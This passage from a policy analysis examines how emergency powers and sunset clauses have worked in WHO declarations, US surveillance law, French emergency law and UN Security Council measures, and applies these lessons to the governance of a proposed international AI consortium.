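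Critics also suspected that the drug industry had influenced WHO, which kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. An investigation in the British Medical Journal and a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly both attacked this secrecy. WHO replied that it was protecting the members from lobbying. That was a real risk, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether members had ties to companies that sold vaccines.

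In 2011 an official review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the secrecy and the confusion over severity. The charge that WHO had exaggerated the danger is also weaker than it looked in 2010. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people had died, most of them under 65. That is similar to the toll of influenza in an ordinary year, though ordinary influenza mostly kills old people.

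After the dispute, WHO began to publish committee members' names and interests. In 2013 it replaced the six phases with a looser scheme that left each country to judge its own risk, so WHO no longer told governments what to do when it made a global announcement. Heath thought governments were unlikely to sign automatic contracts again soon. In E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen calls the aftermath a rollback of WHO's authority. The rollback was fairly limited, because the Director-General kept the power to declare emergencies and issue recommendations, and the Regulations did not change.

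The review noted that some committee members felt uneasy about giving scientific advice with such large political and financial effects, and that problem remains. One suggestion was for WHO to convene separate committees for science and policy, but it did not. Heath argues that expertise can't settle whether a situation justifies extraordinary power, since that depends on how people weigh the harms on each side. A consortium's engineers might know better than anyone how fast an attack would spread, but that wouldn't qualify them to decide whether a city should go without electricity to stop it.

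### Ebola in 2014 and the cost of holding back

The best evidence against WHO's critics is how slowly it responded to Ebola in West Africa five years after swine flu. In March 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that an Ebola outbreak in Guinea was unprecedented in scale. WHO played this down. For months it let its regional office for Africa and the governments concerned lead the response, although people inside and outside WHO had long known that the regional offices were weak and open to political influence.

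On 20 July a passenger from Liberia carried the virus by air to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. WHO treated this as the moment the outbreak became an international problem, and Chan declared an emergency on 8 August. Heath finds the reasoning "paper thin". The Regulations require only a risk of international spread, and Ebola had already reached three countries by land. More than 900 people had died by the time of the declaration, and the epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

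Some diplomats suggested that WHO had hesitated because of the criticism over swine flu. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and there were other reasons for the delay. Budget cuts had hit WHO's emergency units, and the affected governments feared the economic damage of a declaration. WHO had the legal authority to declare an emergency in the spring under the existing Regulations, but it lacked staff, money and the will to overrule its regional office. In 2015 the Assembly responded with an emergency fund and a plan for a health workforce, but did not change the Director-General's legal powers.

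The 2026 Ebola outbreak suggests how much an early declaration can achieve. Tedros declared an emergency when laboratories had confirmed only about 30 cases in the Congo and two in Uganda, though hundreds more were suspected. Uganda stopped the spread and had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In the Congo the epidemic kept growing. Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026) reports that by mid-November it had caused more than 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, with 400 to 500 new infections a week, and that two experimental vaccines were only about to enter trials.

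The same declaration covered Uganda and Congo, so it can't explain why they fared differently. Uganda had far fewer cases to begin with, and eastern Congo was at war. When WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in late November, it called for better security and faster research, neither of which it could provide itself. An earlier declaration in 2014 would probably have saved lives, because the American and British troops who built treatment centres might have arrived sooner, but only if it had persuaded their governments to send them.

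### New powers on paper, and a large member gone

The World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the ordinary international emergency, when a disease is spreading widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems. The recommendations that follow are still only advice. Negotiators dropped a proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from their definition. States were unwilling to give WHO the power to issue orders, even after COVID-19 had killed millions of people.

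Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every state that doesn't reject them by a deadline. The 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025. The United States had rejected them that July, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy and several other states also rejected them. States that opt out remain bound by the older rules, so they can refuse WHO's new powers without giving up their membership.

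President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Argentina announced that it would leave too. Neither country needed permission to leave, and neither lost access to vaccines, because WHO doesn't make them.

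The members that stayed adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. It explicitly gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. It isn't in force, and countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*).

Under this annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that share. WHO already has similar contracts for influenza vaccines. The annex would extend them to other diseases and bring WHO closer than it has ever been to controlling a remedy.

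WHO member states have been unable to agree on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to download pathogen sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace who had used their data, so they might share it and still not get vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes calm talks in September that were still dealing with basic matters, such as which pathogens the system should cover. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and some delegates told him they saw no reason to rush. After another round in November, members aimed to finish the annex by the World Health Assembly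 in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### Which of WHO's limits a consortium would share

A consortium's advice wouldn't bind anyone either, unless its treaty or the Security Council gave it more authority, but it could still have serious effects. WHO's warnings hurt Toronto and Hong Kong because travellers acted on them, whatever the governments thought. If a consortium announced that a country's networks were infected, foreign banks and airlines might disconnect from them within hours.

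The greatest difference between WHO and the consortium is that the consortium would own the remedy, at least in a cyberattack. China could reject WHO's advice in 2003 and still treat its patients, because WHO had no treatment to withhold. A government that rejected the consortium's advice might have to do without the only system able to repair its power grid. The difference would be smaller in a pandemic, because the consortium would depend on other people's factories and clinics, as WHO does.

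WHO also needs things from its members, including weak ones. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected that it couldn't afford the vaccines companies would make from them. This gave it enough leverage to start the negotiations that produced WHO's influenza contracts. A consortium would need money, chips and electricity, and the countries able to supply these could bargain with it as Indonesia did with WHO. A poor country with no chip industry would have little to withhold, except perhaps access to its own networks.

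Leaving the project would probably also be much harder than leaving WHO. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that left and then trained its own frontier models would lose all AI-related trade, and any member that left might lose access to systems its hospitals relied on. The United States would be an exception because it would hold half of the data centres and most of the votes, and the project could hardly survive without it. The threat to leave would therefore protect the United States much better than the other members, whereas almost any country can bear the consequences of leaving WHO.

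Finally, outsiders can check what WHO says. Médecins Sans Frontières had doctors in Guinea in 2014 and could contradict WHO within days, and universities and national laboratories can sequence a virus themselves. Few people outside an AI consortium could check its claim that an attack was still going on.

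## Whether sunset clauses hold in national emergency laws

With a sunset clause, a consortium would have to keep showing that it needed an emergency power, or lose it. National legislatures have put such clauses into many emergency laws. American and French legislators have usually renewed the powers and made many of them permanent. But they have also used the deadlines to add limits, and a few powers have ended.

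A deadline can have four outcomes:

- expiry, in which the power ends;
- renewal unchanged, in which only the end date moves;
- renewal with limits, in which the power continues under tighter rules;
- transfer into permanent law, in which legislators remove the end date or copy the power into a law that has none.

Transfer into permanent law does the most to complete a ratchet, because nobody has to defend the power again.

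### The PATRIOT Act's temporary powers

The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks, to make it easier to search and wiretap suspects. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists 16 surveillance provisions that were to expire on 31 December 2005. Eleven others in the same part of the act had no end date, including one that let police search a property and tell the owner later.

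By the end of 2005, both chambers of Congress had passed bills to renew the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act but had not agreed on a final text, so they postponed the deadline twice, by about five weeks each time. The president signed the final version on 9 March 2006, a day before the last deadline. The new law made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

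Congress had little evidence that it needed some of the Patriot Act powers it renewed. Section 201 let police seek wiretaps for more terrorism offences, and section 202 did the same for serious computer fraud. An official testified that investigators had used section 201 four times, in two cases, and section 202 twice. One of the cases concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had tried to buy grenades to bomb abortion clinics, and critics could argue that older wiretap laws already covered it. Congress made both sections permanent. A rarely used power may still be useful, since terrorist attacks are rare too, but rare use also meant that few people had a reason to fight the renewal.

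Two provisions kept a sunset. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones, and section 215 let the FBI demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, such as business records. From 2006 they had the same deadlines as the "lone wolf" provision of 2004, which allowed surveillance of a suspected foreign terrorist without evidence of links to a group or government. Section 215 reached ten deadlines in all. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists nine, and *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* adds the one on 10 March 2006.

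| Expiry date of section 215 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Renewed unchanged for five weeks |
| 3 February 2006 | Renewed unchanged for five weeks |
| 10 March 2006 | Renewed with limits until the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Renewed unchanged for two months, in a defence spending act |
| 28 February 2010 | Renewed unchanged for a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Renewed unchanged for three months |
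| 27 May 2011 | Renewed unchanged for four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Expired, then renewed with limits a day later |
| 15 December 2019 | Renewed unchanged for three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Expired |

In September 2009, the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never relied on the lone wolf provision in an investigation, but Congress kept renewing it for another ten years.

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency had used Section 215 since 2006 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom and when. Congress had renewed the section four times during those years, while most of the public didn't know about the bulk collection. A sunset clause forces a decision on renewal, but it doesn't give outsiders the facts they need to influence that decision. If a consortium kept its emergency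 work secret, its powers could likewise be renewed many times without the public knowing how they were used.

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 required the government to name a specific person, account or device when requesting records, and barred it from asking for everything held by a phone company or everything from a whole state. Under a narrower programme, the government could still collect the records of a suspect's contacts and of those contacts' contacts. In 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth of data.

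By 2020 the programme had few supporters. The House of Representatives passed a bill to end it and renew the rest of section 215. The Senate passed a different version in May, two months after the deadline. President Trump threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed on a final text.

The law then went back to its wording of 25 October 2001. The Department of Justice confirmed this in a letter to two senators, but said the government can still use the expired powers in investigations that began before the deadline and for offences that took place before it. An investigation of a terrorist group can stay open for decades, so part of section 215 could remain in use long after it expired.

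The digital rights group EFF warned that Congress might revive the expired provisions, as it had in 2015, but Congress did not. Section 215 is therefore a fairly good example of a sunset clause that worked, although it took more than 18 years, a huge leak and a dispute between the president and Congress.

### Section 702, which expired without stopping

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, and agencies need no separate order for each target. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans in contact with those targets, and critics want them to get a warrant before searching for those Americans' messages.

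Section 702 replaced a law that had expired. In August 2007, Congress gave the government similar powers for six months under the Protect America Act. That act lapsed in February 2008, but Congress passed a fuller version, including section 702, five months later, so the lapse did not permanently end the power.

| Expiry date of section 702 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed unchanged for five years |
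| 31 December 2017 | Renewed unchanged for 19 days |
| 19 January 2018 | Renewed with modest limits until the end of 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Renewed unchanged until April |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed with limits for two years |
| 20 April 2026 | Renewed for ten days |
| 30 April 2026 | Renewed until 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Expired |

The Senate missed its midnight deadline only slightly in 2024, so The Philadelphia Inquirer considered June 2026 the law's first meaningful lapse. The 2024 act tightened the rules for searches about Americans but widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help. Legislators can therefore use a renewal to add powers as well as limits.

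A dispute over an appointment also contributed to the 2026 lapse. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal ally with no known experience in national security, as acting intelligence director. The House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198. Some Republicans who had wanted more protection for Americans for years also voted against it. The deadline gave these members a say over who would hold the power, which they might not have had under a permanent law.

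Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had warned the day before that failing to renew the law "could be fatal", according to California Insider. But collection continued. Any order already in force lasts until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), and the court had reportedly approved a new one-year order in March 2026, a month before the April deadline.

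In November, Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. The court's orders run out on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter that relays his testimony from The Intercept. Clayton still wanted Congress to act soon, because internet companies might refuse to cooperate under an expired law. If they did, the court could order them to comply and hold them in contempt.

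A consortium could use the same kind of clause to get around its own deadline. If its right to enter power grids ended every April, but each permit it had already issued stayed valid for a year, it could issue new permits in March and carry on almost as before. Some extension is sensible, so that a repair team doesn't have to leave a hospital's network halfway through a repair, but a few weeks would be enough.

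Supporters of section 702 have also tried to choose when Congress votes on it and what else is in the same bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted a renewal before the newly elected Congress met in January 2027, because he expected the new one to pass "a very different 702". His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, thought renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Campaigners objected that members would then have no separate vote on a warrant rule. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to put section 702 into the annual defence bill.

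If Congress fails to renew it by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. In June, Cotton and another senator asked the administration to find other ways to get the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Even if the power expires completely, the executive might claim a similar one on another legal basis.

Sections 215 and 702 have reached 18 deadlines between them. Congress renewed the power unchanged at 12 of these, renewed it with added limits at four and let it expire at two. These totals understate the effect of the sunsets, because nine of the 12 unchanged renewals lasted less than six months and mostly gave Congress time to finish negotiating. At the other nine deadlines, Congress renewed the power unchanged three times, added limits four times and let it expire twice.

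That record is respectable, but it covers only powers controversial enough to keep their deadlines. The 14 PATRIOT Act provisions that became permanent in 2006 had no further deadlines. If each counted as one decision, becoming permanent would be by far the most common outcome.

### How France made emergency powers ordinary

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during terrorist attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. Under a 1955 law, the government can keep a state of emergency in force for 12 days, after which Parliament must approve any extension. Police could search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes.

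| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Parliament extends the emergency for three months |
| February 2016 | Parliament extends it for three months |
| May 2016 | Parliament extends it for two months |
| July 2016 | Parliament extends it for six months |
| January 2017 | Parliament extends it until July |
| July 2017 | Parliament extends it until 1 November |
| 1 November 2017 | The emergency ends, and four of its powers continue in ordinary law until the end of 2020 |
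| 31 December 2020 | Parliament extends the four powers for seven months |
| 31 July 2021 | Parliament has made the four powers permanent |

On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said he planned to let the state of emergency end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. A week later, Parliament extended the emergency by six months in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2016-987 du 21 juillet 2016* (2016). The legislators' decision is understandable, but the deadline fell when fear was at its height, as any fixed deadline can.

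President Emmanuel Macron's government ended the emergency in 2017 by writing milder versions of four powers into ordinary law. Officials could set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict the movements of individual suspects and search homes. They now needed a judge's approval to search a home, for example, and could no longer confine a suspect to an area smaller than a municipality. Because these powers still restricted freedom severely, Parliament gave them their own sunset clause and required an annual report on their use.

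In December 2020, a French Senate committee already wanted to remove the sunset clause because it thought the powers had worked well. The National Assembly and the government preferred another short extension. Within months the government itself proposed making the powers permanent, and the committee complained in the Sénat's *Le projet de loi relatif à la prévention d’actes de terrorisme* (2021) that the delay had served no purpose. Article 1 of the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) made the powers permanent with a single sentence repealing the paragraph that contained the end date.

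The 2021 bill also narrowed some powers and widened others. It limited how long a security zone could last, but let officials close buildings attached to a place of worship and seize computers if someone blocked access to them during a search. It made permanent a surveillance technique that Parliament had introduced as an experiment in 2015, in which software looks for suspicious patterns in the population's online activity. The Senate committee accepted this, but wanted the software's newer use of full web addresses to remain an experiment.

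France's sunset clauses had some value. They gave Parliament eight opportunities to end the powers before the final vote, and the 2017 version was less harsh than the original. But the date the state of emergency expired is misleading on its own, because much of what it allowed stayed in force.

### Emergencies that American presidents renew themselves

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. The president, who holds the emergency powers, can therefore keep them from expiring by signing a notice.

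President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency for more than four decades, and it is now the oldest in force. About 50 national emergencies were in force in 2026, most of them used for economic sanctions.

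The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. Congress lost this power because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, won permission to stay in the country. The House of Representatives then cancelled that permission under a law that let either chamber overrule such decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

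Hundreds of provisions in other laws had the same flaw, including the one for ending emergencies. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Since a president will usually veto an attempt to end an emergency he wants to keep, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end it. If every member votes, the president can keep the emergency going with the support of 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 House members. This is a reverse veto. The 1985 change made emergency powers harder to end without reducing the powers themselves.

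In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those majorities would have been enough under the 1976 rule, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021.

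Congress was also supposed to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue. For over 40 years it mostly ignored this duty. In March 2025, House leaders went further to avoid voting on emergencies that Trump had declared to impose tariffs. Under the act, a resolution to end an emergency must reach a vote within a set number of calendar days, so the House passed a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count toward the deadline.

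Congress has ended only one national emergency by joint resolution, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so the case doesn't show that Congress could end an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

In MacAskill's plan for an AI consortium, the United States would hold a reverse veto from the start. The history of the National Emergencies Act suggests that a consortium could also acquire one later, by accident. A founding treaty might let member states end an emergency power by simple majority, and a court or a later agreement might then remove that rule but leave the power in place.

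### What ended after COVID-19

The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act 2020 is a clearer success. Parliament passed it in less than a week in March, giving ministers wide powers to detain people who might be infectious, ban gatherings and close premises. Most of its provisions were to expire after two years. Ministers could end them sooner, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them.

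The House of Commons voted to keep the temporary provisions of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Ministers still dropped some of them during 2021, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. A few, mainly concerning courts and sick pay, were extended by up to six months. Parliament made wider use of video links in criminal courts permanent. That was an improvement that might have come anyway, and it is quite different from a permanent power to detain the sick.

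But the government gave up less under this sunset clause than it might seem. Ministers had based England's lockdowns mainly on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which is permanent, so they could still make new lockdown rules after the old ones ended. Many provisions of the 2020 act had become unnecessary, and no ministry had a lasting use for its harshest powers.

Several American states withdrew power from their governors during or after the pandemic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, cites Michigan, Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Ohio. In Michigan, a 1976 law required the governor to get the legislature's approval to use emergency powers for more than 28 days. When the legislature refused in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state's Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law that October. Until then, the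 28-day limit had little effect because the older law gave the governor much the same powers without a deadline.

Pennsylvania had a problem similar to the one in *Chadha*. Its legislature voted in June 2020 to end the governor's COVID-19 declaration, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that this required the governor's signature. In May 2021, voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority can end it sooner without the governor's agreement. Legislators ended the COVID-19 declaration in June 2021.

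The Kentucky and Ohio legislatures passed their limits over their governors' vetoes. Cato supports such limits but regrets that they came only after governors had used the powers, which made the limits more partisan than necessary. Republican legislators or judges led the effort in all four states, and every governor except Ohio's was a Democrat. Some of the support probably came from opposition to a particular governor, and some from opposition to lockdowns. Either way, the people who voted for the limits had lived under the powers, which had affected nearly everyone. But most people might not notice an AI consortium's access to the power grids they depended on.

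### When the threat continues

A renewal isn't a failure if the danger is still there. Parliament would have been foolish to end wartime powers in 1942 just because a 1939 law set that date. Defenders of section 702 make this argument. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, warning that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security". Officials credit the power with helping to stop terrorist plots, investigate ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure and find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri, whom an American drone killed in 2022. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, adds that officials considered it more important than ever during a fragile ceasefire in the American war with Iran.

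These benefits may well be real, but some have little to do with the original reason for the power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against surveillance, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) that agencies now use a temporary counter-terrorism power against drug trafficking and for cybersecurity. A new use can justify passing a new law for that purpose, but it isn't evidence that the old emergency continues. The Iran emergency is similar. The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026, so relations have clearly not returned to normal, but the hostages whose capture justified the emergency went home 45 years ago.

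In principle, if nothing bad happened during a lapse, legislators could be more confident that the power was no longer necessary and leave it expired. The existing lapses are poor tests because so much of the power continued. EFF notes that intelligence agencies did not report a disruption when section 215 lapsed in 2015, but the section was back the next day. Clayton's testimony in 2026 shows only that a deadline with generous exceptions does little immediate harm, not that section 702 is unnecessary, since agencies were still using it. This is an argument for letting such deadlines pass when a renewal bill is bad.

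France's Constitutional Council has gone further, holding that some measures must end even if the threat continues. In 2018 it ruled that restrictions on an individual suspect's movements under the 2017 law could last no more than 12 months in total. According to its commentary, such a measure cannot be kept in place just because the threat persists, however serious the threat is. In 2021 the government tried to allow two years for people who had finished prison sentences for terrorism, but the Council struck that down.

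Its reasoning would matter for an AI consortium because the danger of cyberattacks is unlikely to disappear. If the consortium only had to show that the danger persisted, it could do so every year. Under a stricter test, it would have to show that its presence inside a particular network was still necessary, and it could fail that test even while attacks continued elsewhere.

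## Time limits on international powers, and who must act to end them

An end date matters even more in the UN Security Council than in a national parliament, which can usually repeal a law by majority vote. If a Council measure has no end date, one permanent member can veto its repeal and keep it in force against the wishes of the other 14 members. With an end date, one permanent member can instead end the measure by vetoing its renewal.

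The Council has adopted both open-ended measures and measures that expire unless renewed. The United States kept the embargo on Iraq, which had no end date, for years after many other members had turned against it. Many members also turned against an immunity for peacekeepers that had to be renewed every 12 months, and the United States lost it despite wanting to keep it.

### The embargo on Iraq

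Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in Resolution 661. Thirteen members voted in favour, none voted against, and Cuba and Yemen abstained, according to SIPRI's *UN Security Council voting record on Resolutions 661, 687, 1483, and 1546* (2016). The embargo had no end date, which probably seemed unimportant when its aim was to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. A US-led coalition drove them out in February 1991.

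The Council then kept the embargo for a new purpose. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to accept inspections. It had a different rule for ending each part of the embargo:

- The Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which no longer covered food and medicine, every 60 days.
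- The ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed.
- The ban on selling arms to Iraq would continue until the Council decided otherwise.

The ban continued if a 60-day review ended without a decision, so the reviews were not the strict time limit they appeared to be. No review lifted the ban. In September 1998 the Council suspended the reviews because Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors.

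In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called this power to block an ending the reverse veto. By early 1995 the permanent members were openly divided over sanctions on Iraq. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995) reports that Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the conditions for selling oil again. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq first comply with all relevant resolutions, including one on its repression of its own people, although the clause on oil did not mention repression. American officials did not think Iraq's government could stay in power if it stopped the repression, so in practice they were asking for a different government.

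The vague conditions strengthened the reverse veto because each permanent member could decide for itself what counted as compliance, and Iraq had no court in which to challenge its decision.

Still, the Americans and British had good reasons to distrust Iraq. The chief inspector, Rolf Ekeus, said that monitoring was in place but doubted Iraq's account of its past biological and chemical weapons. Later in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. If the embargo had expired that spring, Iraq would have regained its oil income while hiding those weapons.

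Meanwhile, the Council put a time limit on the relief from the embargo. The oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods, and the Council approved it for 180 days at a time. If the Council had failed to agree on a renewal, the full embargo would have returned. The programme fed 60 per cent of Iraq's population, according to Uppsala University, so any government that threatened to block a renewal was threatening a large part of the country's food supply.

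In 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, the Council said in Resolution 1284 that it intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC. The suspension would have needed renewing, so the United States could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing a renewal. This might have made Washington more willing to risk a suspension. But Iraq refused to let the inspectors in until late 2002, and the Council never suspended the sanctions.

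The trade embargo ended only after the United States had invaded Iraq and wanted the country's oil trade to resume. By then a different member, Russia, had a reason to block the ending, and it argued that inspectors should first certify that Iraq had disarmed. Russia gave way in May 2003, and Resolution 1483 passed by 14 votes to none, with Syria not taking part (United Nations, *Security Council Lifts Sanctions on Iraq, Approves UN Role, Calls for Appointment*, 2003). The inspectors had still not certified that Iraq had no banned weapons (PBS, 2003).

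Other measures against Iraq lasted much longer, and the Council had to end each of them with a further decision.

| Measure | When it ended |
|---|---|
| General trade and financial embargo | May 2003 |
| Ban on arms for the Iraqi government | June 2004 |
| Mandate of the UNMOVIC inspectors | June 2007 |
| Special restrictions on weapons programmes and civilian nuclear work | December 2010 |
| International control of oil income through the Development Fund for Iraq | June 2011 |
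| Compensation for the invasion of Kuwait | February 2022 |

The United Nations' *Security Council Takes Action to End Iraq Sanctions, Terminate Oil-For-Food Programme* (2010) quotes the American vice-president, Joe Biden, declaring the "dark era of Saddam Hussein" over. The weapons restrictions had remained in force for more than seven years after the fall of the government they were meant to restrain. Iraq still had to pay 5 per cent of its oil export income into the compensation fund, which was a debt rather than an emergency power. It finished paying about $52 billion in 2022, more than 30 years after its invasion of Kuwait.

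If the Council gave an AI consortium an open-ended right to enter networks during a cyberattack, that right could outlast the attack, because a permanent member that benefited from the access could argue that the networks were not yet safe. A resolution might also contain several powers, such as access, monitoring and control of data centres, so governments could end the most unpopular one and still be subject to the others ten years later.

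### The immunity that ran out

The International Criminal Court (ICC) began work on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined it and feared that the court might prosecute American soldiers for political reasons. In May 2002 the United States announced that it would oppose renewing any UN peacekeeping mission unless the Security Council protected those soldiers from the court, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422 . 1487* (2016). It then vetoed a renewal of the mission in Bosnia.

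The Security Council gave way on 12 July, when Resolution 1422 asked the International Criminal Court not to proceed for 12 months against peacekeepers from countries outside its treaty. *Security Council asks ICC not to bring cases against peacekeepers from States* (UN News, 2002) reports that the vote was unanimous. According to the United Nations' history of Council practice, the Council also stated that it intended to renew the request every year for as long as necessary, but each renewal would still need nine votes and no veto.

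The 12-month limit came from the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, and its history shows how much a default rule can matter. Under a 1994 draft, the court could not prosecute anyone over a situation the Council was dealing with under Chapter VII unless the Council gave permission. Any permanent member could have blocked a case by vetoing that permission. Singapore proposed reversing the rule, and the final treaty lets the court proceed unless the Council asks it to wait, for 12 months at a time. A permanent member that wants to stop a case now has to win a Council vote, which any other permanent member can veto.

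The United States won the first renewal. According to the United Nations (2003), Canada, Jordan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand and Switzerland asked for a public debate beforehand because the decision affected every country that had joined the court. The Council then adopted Resolution 1487 by 12 votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining (Washington File, *U.N. Security Council Releases Resolution on Immunity for Peacekeepers*, 2003).

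By the next deadline, on 30 June 2004, newspapers had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had welcomed the compromise in 2002, but he now urged members to vote against renewing the immunity. He called the proposal an "unfortunate signal" (The Washington Times, 2004). The United States could not find the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft on 23 June (Leopold and Arieff, 2004, *US Drops UN Measure to Shield Its Soldiers Abroad*). The immunity expired a week later.

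The opponents could have blocked the draft without vetoing it or even voting against it, because seven abstentions would have left it one vote short. If the immunity had had no end date, they would have needed nine votes to repeal it, and the United States could have vetoed the repeal.

The timing also helped them. The deadline fell two months after the Abu Ghraib photographs appeared, whereas the French Parliament had to decide on its state of emergency just after the attack in Nice.

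The default rule was probably not the only reason for the different results. By 2004 the United States had other ways to protect its soldiers, including bilateral agreements with nearly 90 countries, and RFE/RL (2004) reports that this was part of why the United States gave up the annual immunity. It might have fought much harder for the Iraq embargo. It had also obtained an immunity with no end date in a 2003 resolution on Liberia, which gave countries that had not joined the court's treaty sole jurisdiction over the peacekeepers they sent there. The idea behind the annual immunity therefore survived in narrower resolutions.

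The Daily Star's *US drops quest for ICC immunity for its troops* (2004) reported fears that the US would start vetoing peacekeeping missions. The US did not, so the Council lost little by letting the immunity lapse. The Council can lose more when a measure expires. In 2014 it authorised UN aid convoys to enter rebel-held parts of Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. The authorisation had to be renewed regularly, and Russia, Syria's ally, used the deadlines to cut the number of crossings to one. In July 2023 Russia vetoed another renewal, and the authorisation expired. Syria allowed the convoys to continue soon afterwards, but they now depended on its permission.

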